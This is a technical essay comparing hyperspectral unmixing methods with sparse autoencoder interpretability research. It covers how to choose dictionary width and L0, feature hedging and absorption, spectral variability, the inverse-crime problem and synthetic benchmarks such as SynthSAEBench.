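Chemists have to decide how many components the data contains before they can compute a feasible band, because a band covers every admissible answer with that number of components and none with a different number. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues, 2012) lists the number of endmembers among the unknowns of unmixing, and variation in their spectra among the reasons the problem is hard. The two are related because a material whose spectrum changes from place to place can look like several materials.

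Remote sensing analysts often estimate the number of components from the data. SAE developers choose this number, and they also choose L0, either directly or through a sparsity penalty.

### Counting dimensions in a noisy scene

Mixtures of $r$ linearly independent spectra span $r$ dimensions, so without noise the analyst could find $r$ by counting the nonzero eigenvalues of the data's correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the data's power in one direction. Noise adds power in every direction, so an estimator must distinguish weak materials from noise.

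The simplest rule keeps enough directions to explain 95% or 99% of the variance, which assumes noise accounts for no more than the remaining 5% or 1%. Suppose four materials account for 90% of the variance in a 200-band image, and noise accounts for the other 10%, spread evenly over all 200 dimensions. Each noise direction holds 0.05% of the variance, so the 95% rule keeps about 100 components instead of four. *Unsupervised hyperspectral data mining and bioimaging by information entropy* (2022) compares estimators on data with known numbers of endmembers. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 1, both the 95% and 99% rules greatly overestimated the number of endmembers in all but one case.

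*Estimation of number of spectrally distinct signal sources in hyperspectral imagery* (Chang and Du, 2004) introduced virtual dimensionality, the minimum number of distinct signal sources that characterise the data. The usual test for it, the Harsanyi–Farrand–Chang test, compares each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which includes the average spectrum, with the corresponding eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which leaves it out. Noise that averages zero raises both equally, so a gap between them suggests a signal. The analyst sets a false-alarm rate, and the test counts the gaps too large to be noise at that rate.

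With more than 200 bands, the test makes more than 200 such comparisons, so a false-alarm rate of 1% for each would add about two spurious components. *Virtual dimensionality of hyperspectral data* proposes limiting the expected share of detected components that are spurious, instead of the false-alarm rate for each comparison. In the 2022 benchmark, noise did not change the test's estimates, but they were correct in only four of nine cases.

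HySime, short for hyperspectral signal identification by minimum error, has no such rate to set. It first estimates the noise, by predicting each band from the others and treating the remainder as noise. It then chooses the set $K$ of directions that minimises

$$\text{error}(K) = \sum_{j \notin K} s_j + \sum_{j \in K} \nu_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the power of the signal along direction $j$ and $\nu_j$ is the power of the noise. Dropping a direction loses its signal and keeping it lets in its noise, so HySime keeps a direction only if the signal is stronger. *Unsupervised Diffusion and Volume Maximization-Based Clustering of Hyperspectral Images* (2022) prefers it to virtual dimensionality, which is highly sensitive to small changes in the spectra and settings. HySime still depends on additive noise and a good estimate of it. *Estimating the Intrinsic Dimension of Hyperspectral Images Using an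 Eigen-Gap Approach* (2015) also estimates the noise first, allows it to differ between bands, and then looks for a gap between successive eigenvalues.

These methods measure power, so they can miss a material that covers only a few pixels. *A theory of high-order statistics-based virtual dimensionality for hyperspectral imagery* attributes part of the problem to the concept of virtual dimensionality, which lacks a definition of a "spectrally distinct signature". An analyst looking for rare anomalies needs a different count of signatures from an analyst mapping the main ground cover.

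### Four, five or six materials in one scene

The Urban scene is a 1995 aerial image of Copperas Cove, Texas, with 307 × 307 pixels, each two metres square. *Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Zhu, 2017) gives three reference answers for the materials in it. The most detailed separates soil from asphalt road and splits roofs into two classes, one of them labelled "Roof2/shadow". All three are defensible, because what counts as a pure material depends on the task. Researchers have also counted 10, 12 and 14 minerals in a standard image of Cuprite, Nevada, partly because some variants of kaolinite have nearly the same spectrum.

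Zhu tested five unmixing algorithms against each answer. The table shows the errors for two of them, converted from radians to degrees. Vertex component analysis picks extreme pixels one after another, and the sparse factorisation fits non-negative spectra and abundances together.

| Endmembers | Reference materials | Vertex component analysis: average error | Same method: tree only | Sparse factorisation: average error | Same method: tree only |
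|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Asphalt road, grass, tree, roof | 22.2° | 12.1° | 13.0° | 5.6° |
| 5 | Asphalt, grass, tree, roof, soil | 29.7° | 26.9° | 5.5° | 3.8° |
| 6 | Asphalt, grass, tree, roof 1, roof 2/shadow, soil | 31.4° | 36.5° | 7.0° | 3.6° |

The errors don't show which number of endmembers is right. Vertex component analysis did best with four and the sparse factorisation with five, although the sparse factorisation's abundances were most accurate with six. The number also affected the error for "tree", even though that material has the same label in all three answers. Under vertex component analysis, its error tripled between four endmembers and six. Some of this may be chance, because the algorithm starts from a random direction.

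### What a wrong number does to the other components

An unmixing model with too few endmembers assigns the missing material to the endmembers it has. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* (2026) describes an image in which people had labelled moss, pebbles, sticks and leaves, but which also contained shadows. With four endmembers, the model assigned the shadows to the moss endmember, and its endmember for sticks became a mixture of sticks and moss. With six, it separated moss from shadow. Adding two more split the pebble and shadow endmembers but barely changed the abundances of the labelled materials.

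Extra components do more harm when their spectra overlap. *A Spectral Library and Method for Sparse Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images* (2024) concerns fluorescence measurements that help surgeons find the edges of brain tumours. The reconstruction error stopped improving significantly after four reference spectra, but when all nine were available, many received non-zero abundances without visibly improving the fit. A surgeon who took those abundances literally would infer the presence of substances that the data gave little reason to include.

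Some algorithms remove surplus components during the fit. *Low-rank and Sparse NMF for Joint Endmembers' Number Estimation and Blind Unmixing* (2017) describes a simulation in which the data contained four endmembers and the fit started with ten. Six shrank to zero, and the remaining four resembled the true spectra. SAE developers, by contrast, often add a term to the training objective that revives features that have stopped activating, so the final dictionary stays close to the chosen size.

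### Why the estimators cannot count dictionary features

Counting dimensions gives the number of components only if each component adds one dimension. SPIE's *Virtual dimensionality for hyperspectral imagery* bases this approach on the pigeonhole principle, with each source needing its own dimension. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so an eigenvalue test could never count more than 2,304 features, whether the model had 3,000 or 3 million.

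An analyst could instead look for the point where extra components stop helping, as with the tumour spectra. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The first doubling of the dictionary reduced the squared error by 18%, and the last still reduced it by 6% at almost the same L0, so there was no clear point where extra features stopped helping.

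Leask and colleagues also moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features lowered the error, which meant they were new to the smaller SAE. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and its closest match among the 768 features of the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Other features raised the error because the smaller SAE already represented much the same information.

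Other features came from splitting, in which a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) that split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Some features of larger SAEs instead combined several features from smaller SAEs. For example, if each input is a shape in one of three colours, and there are three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features and use two per input, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations and use one per input. The larger SAE is sparser, but its "blue square" feature is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

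To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It represented each direction as a combination of about four of 2,304 more general components. The direction for "Einstein" combined components for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they were not simply sums of those components.

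Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing a width to suit the task. Researchers choose the number of endmembers for Urban in the same way, but an SAE's width is less informative than that number. Zhu's three answers for Urban form a hierarchy, in which merging the two roof classes turns six materials into five. Merging the features of a wide SAE does not generally produce a narrower one, because a feature such as "blue square" has two parents, "blue" and "square".

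### Too few features, and too few active at once

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show why a narrow dictionary distorts the features it does contain. Suppose that 30% of inputs contain only "animal", 10% contain both "animal" and "dog", and the rest contain neither. The two directions are orthogonal, both have strength 1, and the SAE has room for one feature. If that feature points exactly along "animal", the average squared error is 0.1. If it tilts towards "dog" by an angle $\varphi$, the error is

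$$0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\varphi - 0.1(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)^2.$$

The minimum is about 0.07, at 17 degrees. Training on reconstruction therefore favors the wrong direction, an effect Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. Swapping the two percentages, so that most animals are dogs, moves the best angle to 40 degrees. The cosine with "animal" is then 0.76, still above Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7.

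Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 features and continuing the training. If an existing feature had contained part of a new one, it should lose that part, and its direction should move along the new feature's. They compared this movement with movement along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was present at every width they tried, from 128 to 65,536. In one case, a new feature for CSS stylesheets had its largest effect on an existing feature for the HTML attribute that links to them. Similarly, the extra endmember in the moss image took the shadow out of "moss". The test also works well for SAEs, although it requires more training.

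A wider dictionary reduces hedging but encourages absorption. For example, a feature for cities in the United States may fail to activate on New York and Detroit because each city has its own feature, whose direction already includes the component for US cities. The sparsity objective causes this, as it did when "animal" became "animal, unless it is a dog". Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries hedge more. Chanin and colleagues improved several scores by adjusting the weight on each inner dictionary, but they show that a single weight cannot always remove both errors for every feature.

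Setting L0 too low has an effect like hedging, even when the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic activations from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 active per input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture, but the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary under the same limit. They also prove that, below the true L0, small changes to the true dictionary can reduce the error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. SAEs are commonly ranked by reconstruction error at a given L0, which would place the true dictionary below the mixed one here.

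The mixtures depend on the correlations between features. If two features often occur together, each contains some of the other, and if they rarely do, each contains a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a little of the opposite of "Harry Potter". Setting L0 too high did less damage. At 18, the SAE still learned many correct features. An SAE that started at 20 recovered when they lowered L0 to 11, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

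### Estimating L0 from the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right L0. If an SAE with the wrong L0 mixes features together, its decoder directions should be more alike than at the true L0, because they share components. They therefore train SAEs at many values of L0 and compute the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value.

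Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, using SAEs with 32,768 features. The average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of features were also best at predicting labelled properties of text near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this measure. But for one layer of Gemma, the average cosine had a broad, shallow minimum. The researchers recommend the method more for ruling out bad values of L0 than for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, so one value may not suit a whole dictionary.

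The method also favours dictionaries whose directions are far apart. That was correct for the orthogonal features in the main synthetic tests. But a model might represent related concepts with similar directions, and the wrong dictionary could then have the lowest average cosine.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a reason to prefer a lower L0. They paraphrased texts and measured how often features stayed active. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, raising the limit on active features from 32 to 128 reduced the average rate for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though reconstruction improved. Changing the width made almost no difference. The higher limit left many features close to the cutoff, where a small change in wording could displace them. This result conflicts with the recommendation of an L0 of about 200 partly because the criteria differ,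 since a rare feature may correctly represent a particular wording and switch off when that wording changes. The models also differ, and Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on only 10 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the SAEs with 32,768 features.

No existing method reliably estimates L0 or width from a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discuss two other attempts. One chooses the SAE that gives the shortest total description of the data, but it can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. The other adds features to each input until their combined length approaches that of the activation, but it has its own setting to choose and tends to give a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical. Leask and colleagues offer no rule for choosing width. For now, SAE researchers can report several answers, as is done for the Urban scene,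 and check whether a conclusion holds at neighbouring widths and values of L0.

### One material, many spectra

Counting components also assumes that each one is a single vector, but a real material's spectrum often varies. Wet soil is darker than dry soil, and grain size changes a mineral's absorption bands. *Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry* (2019) also lists changes in lighting, ground slope and the chlorophyll content of plants. If the model allows only one spectrum per material, a shaded roof may need its own endmember, which is one possible explanation for "Roof2/shadow".

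The simplest correction gives each material a scaling factor $\psi_k$ that can change from pixel to pixel:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_k\psi_k\mathbf{e}_k + \mathbf{n}.$$

Only the product $a_k\psi_k$ of abundance and scaling factor affects the pixel, so a material that fills the pixel looks the same as one twice as bright that fills half of it. If all materials share one scaling factor, the sum-to-one rule determines that factor. If each has its own, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as that neighbouring pixels have similar factors. SAEs can absorb scaling into their coefficients, because these do not have to add up to one.

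Scaling cannot change the shape of a spectrum, so a more flexible model replaces $\mathbf{e}_k$ with $\mathbf{e}_k + \mathbf{d}_k$, where $\mathbf{d}_k$ is a small change specific to the pixel. The analyst must penalise large changes, or the model could explain any pixel with any material. *Unsupervised Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images Accounting for Endmember Variability* (2014) instead estimates a distribution of spectra for each material.

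An endmember bundle represents a material by a set of spectra, and the material's abundance is the sum over the set. Analysts collect bundles in the field or extract them from the image, and experts can check them, but bundles seldom cover all the variation, and the gaps can lead to poor abundance estimates (*Hyperspectral unmixing with spectral variability using adaptive bundles and double sparsity*, 2018). Ayres, Borsoi and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Multiscale Bundle-Based Hyperspectral Sparse Unmixing Algorithm*, combine bundles with a penalty that favours few materials per pixel and few spectra per material. They note that solutions from the usual penalties are very sensitive to noise. The problem remains open, and *Hyperspectral Unmixing using a Structured Linear Mixing Model with Additive Spectral Variability* (2026) proposes another model.

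### Features that fill a plane

Neural networks also seem to have components that one direction cannot describe. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a plane, and that refusing a request involves several directions. The paper shows that each type of SAE makes its own assumption about the shapes of concepts. A TopK SAE activates a fixed number of features, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number, but they assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the others. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE without either assumption, and it found concepts the others had missed.

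An SAE can split a circular feature without limit. If a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle, and an SAE has $N$ evenly spaced directions in the circle's plane but uses only one at a time, the SAE misses up to $\sin^2(\pi/N)$ of the squared length. This maximum is 19% with seven directions, 5% with 14 and 0.1% with 100, so a wider dictionary can always reduce the error by dividing the year more finely. But three directions 120 degrees apart would reproduce every point exactly if the SAE could use two at once. The number of features here depends on the sparsity limit and the width, so it can't be used to count the model's concepts.

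Barez and colleagues list splitting among the failure modes of SAEs. When an SAE splits a circle into pieces, it would be more accurate to treat the pieces as a bundle and count them as one component. Bundles would also help with absorption. If a researcher grouped "US cities" with "New York" and "Detroit", the group would be active on all of them, just as a bundle's total abundance counts both lit and shaded grass. Bundles would not help with "blue square", which belongs equally to a group for blue things and a group for squares. They also would not make a new feature such as "make sure" redundant.

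An SAE researcher should treat the weekday plane as the component but keep the coordinates within it, because they distinguish Monday from Tuesday. A geologist, by contrast, can usually ignore where a spectrum lies within its bundle, because that position reflects lighting, which is a nuisance variable.

Deciding which features belong together is harder without an expert who can recognise two spectra as the same mineral. The eigenvalue methods could help, even though they cannot count the features in a whole dictionary. A researcher could take a group of similar features, add up their contributions to each activation and estimate the dimension of the result. If fifty features filled only two dimensions, they would be good candidates for a single component. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would need its own noise model because an SAE's errors are not the random sensor noise that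 HySime assumes.

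## Test on synthetic mixtures

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can't directly check an SAE's features against them. With synthetic data, researchers choose the components and amounts, mix them, and score a method on how well it recovers them. Unmixing researchers routinely test new methods this way. SAE researchers do too, and in February 2026 two groups published tests much more demanding than most earlier ones.

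### Building a scene with a known answer

*Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing* (2020) divides making synthetic data into three steps. The analyst generates the abundances, generates each material's spectrum in each pixel, and combines them with a mixing model. Most analysts then add noise.

The spectra usually come from a library of measured materials, because random spectra are too easy to separate. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues compared scenes built from random numbers between 0 and 1 with scenes built from the US Geological Survey's library. The measured spectra are much more alike, so the same noise can cause larger errors in the abundances.

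For the abundances, a common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative shares that add up to one:

$$p(a_1, \dots, a_r) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{r} a_k^{\alpha - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, every mixture is equally likely. Smaller values give mostly near-pure pixels, and larger values give mostly even mixtures. Drawing each pixel separately makes the image look like static, whereas real fields and roofs form patches. Rasti and colleagues therefore centred the distribution on a smooth random field in one of their scenes, which produced patches with steep borders.

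The analyst can also cap the purity of the pixels. *Unsupervised Post-Nonlinear Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images Using a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Algorithm* (2013) describes images of 2,500 pixels that mix green grass, olive green paint and galvanised steel. Every mixture is equally likely, except that no material may exceed 90% of a pixel. The cap rejects only 3% of random draws, but without it the purest pixel of each material would typically be about 98% pure. The cap does the most harm to algorithms that search for extreme pixels. On the linearly mixed image, one such algorithm had an abundance error of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a method that estimates endmembers and abundances together. The test is still fair, because without noise a minimum-volume fit can identify three materials when the cap is above two-thirds.

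Analysts state the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At the 30 dB that Rasti and colleagues used, the noise has a thousandth of the signal's power, and at the 21 dB of the grass, paint and steel images it has about 1/126. The simplest simulated noise is equally strong in every band, but real noise seldom is. The simulation in *A Spectral Library and Method for Sparse Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images* uses noise that grows with the signal, and takes the mean and variance of each abundance from patients' data. But it draws the abundances independently, so it does not reproduce any tendency of two substances to occur together.

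A good set of scenes varies one difficulty at a time. The grass, paint and steel images have the same materials, purity cap and noise level, and differ only in how the materials mix. The scenes of Rasti and colleagues are harder to interpret because the one without pure pixels also has a different number of materials and a library twice as large. If a method fails on it, we can't tell which change was responsible.

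### The inverse crime

Testing a method on data generated with its own model gives it an unfair advantage. Mathematicians call this an inverse crime. Wirgin credits the term to Colton and Kress, who used it in a 1992 book on the scattering of sound and electromagnetic waves (*The inverse crime*, 2018). They advised researchers to generate test data with a program that has "no connection" to the one that solves the problem, "in order to avoid trivial inversion".

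In imaging with electric currents, software divides the object into a mesh of small cells. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends using different meshes for simulation and reconstruction, because a shared mesh gives the reconstruction information that real measurements would not contain.

Zhao, Chen and He (2019), in *A laboratory-created dataset with ground-truth for hyperspectral unmixing evaluation*, object that researchers commonly test unmixing algorithms on data generated from the same mixing model the algorithms assume. An algorithm for bilinear mixing, in which some light reflects off two materials, may beat its rivals on bilinear data. That is weak evidence that it will beat them on a real scene if the mixing there is not exactly bilinear.

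The grass, paint and steel images show how large the advantage can be. One image follows the linear model, another follows a polynomial model that adds a multiple of the square of each band's value, and a third follows a bilinear model. The table gives the errors, multiplied by 100, of a linear method and of the polynomial method that the 2013 paper introduces. On this scale, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

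| Mixing in the image | Linear method: abundance error | Linear method: reconstruction error | Polynomial method: abundance error | Polynomial method: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Polynomial | 10.87 | 1.43 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Bilinear | 4.21 | 1.07 | 1.38 | 0.99 |

The linear method would look excellent to an analyst who tested it only on linear data. On polynomial data, its abundance error is 16 times as large, but its reconstruction error rises by less than half. The bilinear image is more worrying because the reconstruction error is so close to the noise level that an analyst could easily miss the problem, even though the abundance error is six times as large as on linear data.

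The bilinear image also makes the test fairer to the linear method, because neither method in the table assumes a bilinear model. Other remedies are to let each material's spectrum vary between pixels and to copy the noise of a real instrument. *Matrix cofactorization for joint spatial-spectral unmixing of hyperspectral images* (2019) tests its method, which uses both spectra and spatial patterns, on a simulation that does not directly rely on the method's full model. This remedy is only partial, because the pixels in each region of the simulation are still linear mixtures.

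Wirgin argues that the inverse crime, testing a method on data generated by the model it assumes, can be useful. For example, when someone tries to locate a flat mirror from a reflected wave of a single frequency, positions half a wavelength apart give the same reflection. A second frequency solves the problem. Because the data come from exactly the right model, the ambiguity can't be due to a wrong model. A failure in such a test can therefore be more informative than a success. This matters for SAEs because their main synthetic tests all generate data from the sparse linear model that SAEs assume.

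### Simulated rankings on real scenes

Even a varied set of simulations can give a misleading ranking. Rasti and colleagues compared 20 unmixing methods on three simulated scenes, and the best group of methods changed with the scene. Methods that search for extreme pixels did very well when pure pixels were present. Library-based methods did best when the spectra varied. Without pure pixels, blind methods that use the geometry of the simplex did best, and most library-based methods did very poorly. The average endmember error of one method that searches for extreme pixels rose from 0.45 degrees in one scene to 7.09 degrees in another.

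Rasti and colleagues then applied nine of the methods to the Cuprite image, which has a geological reference map. The library-based methods produced the abundance maps closest to the reference for three dominant minerals. These methods used the same library of 498 spectra as in the scene without pure pixels, where methods of this type had done poorly. Rasti and colleagues judged the maps by eye, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that a method can fail on an exactly linear simulation and still be among the best on a real scene.

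The polynomial method's advantage did not clearly carry over to real images either. On simulated polynomial data, its abundance error was one-thirteenth of the linear method's. On two small images of Villelongue, France, the two methods produced similar abundance maps, and their reconstruction errors differed by less than 3%. The polynomial method may still have been more accurate on these images, but checking that would require the true abundances.

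Part of the problem is that researchers can tune a method on simulated data in ways that real data do not allow. Rasti and colleagues, who tuned the settings of their methods, point out that good settings are hard to choose for a real scene because nobody can compute the abundance error there.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features under nearly ideal conditions. They generated each activation as

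$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i \mathbf{f}_i,$$

where the $\mathbf{f}_i$ are random directions in 100 dimensions, $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is not, and $c_i$ is a positive strength that is usually close to 1. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions. This one had 32 times as many, the same ratio as in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real models.

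The features were independent, an average of 20 were present in each activation, and there was no noise. Korznikov and colleagues gave every SAE a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so neither number had to be estimated. A feature again counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction is about 0.8 or more.

In one version of the test, each feature was present in 0.625% of the activations. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

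Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active features, which allows fewer alternative solutions. The result is still surprising because the number of features present varied between activations, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can allow for this variation. The difference therefore probably comes from which solutions training finds rather than which ones each architecture can represent.

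The other version used more realistic frequencies. The rarest features appeared about once in 316,000 activations and the most common about once in 16, with an average of 20 features still present in each activation. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the features despite explaining about 71% of the variance. TopK explained as much and recovered 43%. Almost all the features each method recovered were among the most frequent. The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more features of middling frequency, but missed some of the most common ones.

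These percentages weight rare and common features equally. With this frequency distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most features and still describe a large part of a typical activation. This would be acceptable for summarising ordinary text, but an auditor looking for a rare kind of misbehaviour may need the features that the SAE misses.

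Korznikov and colleagues' test may be harder than a real model in one respect, although they argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. Suppose 20 features are present, each with a strength of 1. Each feature's score is the projection of the activation onto its direction. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so an absent feature's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}/10$, or 0.45. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would score above 1, the average score of a feature that is present. An encoder that knew every true direction would still choose many wrong features if it relied on these scores alone.

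For 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives far less than one false alarm when 80 features are present, but about 270 when 320 are present. If Gemma had at most 73,728 features, in random directions, it would be much less crowded at a low L0 than the synthetic test is. Crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered almost every direction from equally crowded data when the frequencies were equal.

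TopK's lead did not clearly carry over to real activations. On Gemma-2-2B, versions of the TopK SAE with partly random weights remained competitive with the fully trained one, as they did for the other architectures. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's better recovery was an artefact of the simplified data. But on the real model they compared benchmark scores and could not measure recovery. TopK may have recovered more of the true features without improving those scores.

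### A benchmark with related features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Activations are still sums of fixed directions, but the features are related to one another:

- Features can be correlated. The program draws a correlated set of random numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds a threshold.
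- Many features have parents. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 family trees, and a child can be active only when its parent is.
- Siblings exclude one another, as "dog" and "bird" would for a single animal.
- Frequencies follow a power law, so a few features are very common and most are rare.

On average, a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour is about 0.15, compared with roughly 0.35 in the 100-dimensional test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would cause similar crowding in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 features, because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE trained on it.

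They scored each SAE feature as a detector of the true feature closest to it. Precision $P$ is the share of its activations in which the true feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the true feature's appearances that it detects. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Increasing L0 raised recall but lowered precision. Supervised probes, linear classifiers trained with the correct labels, averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect most of these features almost perfectly. The comparison is not quite fair to SAEs, because they must find the features without labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned a detection threshold for each probe but counted an SAE feature as active whenever its coefficient was above zero.

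Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions, which lowered the explained variance of the other SAEs but raised that of Matching Pursuit, even as its recovery got worse. Matching Pursuit picks each feature to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, so it can use accidental overlaps to improve the fit.

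Like the best unmixing simulations, the benchmark also lets researchers change one property at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength and pattern of correlations, the frequencies, the variation in feature strength and the depth of the feature hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs generally remained best at recovering features, and Matching Pursuit SAEs at reconstruction. However, when the strength of each feature varied widely, the standard L1 SAE found the most accurate directions. More variation in strength improved the directions of every SAE but lowered its F1. Strong activations make a direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. Researchers therefore need to score the accuracy of directions separately from detection.

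Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, and their ranking conflicts with that of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With 20 features active, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka came last, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of their five types, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different scores and training procedures. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the Matryoshka SAE a special loss term to revive inactive features, which helped most at low L0. A ranking on this benchmark may therefore reflect how a team trains its SAEs as much as which architecture it uses.

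### What failure and success show

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. They argue that if SAEs fail when every feature is a linear direction, nobody should expect them to succeed on a real language model. This follows only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other ways. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap. An SAE with 4,096 features is also too narrow for 16,384 true ones, which causes hedging even if its architecture is sound. The library-based methods failed on a simulated scene but did well on Cuprite, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring failure on real data from failure on synthetic data.

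The synthetic tests provide good support for a weaker conclusion, that SAEs can fail even when the features are linear directions. So when SAEs perform badly on language models, nonlinear features need not be the explanation, as their defenders might suggest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and attribute the bottleneck to SAE architectures and training rather than to the linear hypothesis. Their data cannot establish this for real models, where both may contribute.

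When a method fails on synthetic data, researchers can learn more about the failure by scoring both the true and learned dictionaries on the training objective, a comparison only synthetic data allows. If the learned dictionary scores worse, training has missed a better solution, and a different optimiser or starting point may help. If it scores better, the objective itself favours wrong features, as it did in the earlier experiment where L0 was too low.

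Success would show that an SAE can recover features from data of that kind, but not that a language model's activations are like that data. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the frequencies changed, so even a nearly perfect result may not hold after one realistic change to the data. Success with the correct width and L0 is also no evidence that a researcher who had to guess them would do as well.

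### A test that breaks the model

Unmixing researchers learned the most about the linear method by applying it to nonlinear data. Researchers could test SAEs the same way by starting from SynthSAEBench and breaking one assumption at a time. Each of these changes borrows from existing work, but no published SAE test appears to cover them all.

| Assumption | How to break it | Closest practice in unmixing |
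|---|---|---|
| Features have random directions | Take the directions from an SAE trained on a real model | Library spectra in place of random numbers |
| Activations contain only features | Add a residual with the same covariance as a real SAE's errors | Noise that matches the instrument |
| A feature always has the same direction | Tilt the direction by up to 30 degrees, depending on the context | Spectra that vary between pixels |
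| Every feature is one-dimensional | Arrange some features in circles, like the days of the week | Bundles of spectra |
| Features simply add up | Add an extra contribution when certain pairs occur together | Bilinear mixing |
| Few features are active at once | Make some features active in more than half of the activations | Highly mixed pixels |

Each change should have several levels of severity. For the residual, the levels should include far more noise than unmixing simulations usually contain. The standard SAEs of Nelson and colleagues left 17% unexplained. If all of that were noise, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 7 dB. Some of it is surely structure the SAEs missed, so 7 dB is a pessimistic level.

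Bilinear mixing cannot transfer unchanged. In a scene, the extra term is the band-by-band product of two spectra, because it describes light that has met both materials. Multiplying two feature directions entry by entry would be meaningless, since the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. The researcher could instead give each interacting pair a direction $\mathbf{q}_{ij}$ of its own:

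$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_i z_i\mathbf{d}_i + \beta\sum_{(i,j)} z_i z_j\,\mathbf{q}_{ij} + \mathbf{n}.$$

Here $\mathbf{n}$ is the residual, and setting $\beta$ to zero removes the interactions. An SAE may learn $\mathbf{q}_{ij}$ as a separate feature, so the researcher should decide in advance whether that counts as correct. Circular features also need a different score, because no single direction is the correct answer. The researcher could measure the angle between the true plane and the plane spanned by the matching SAE features.

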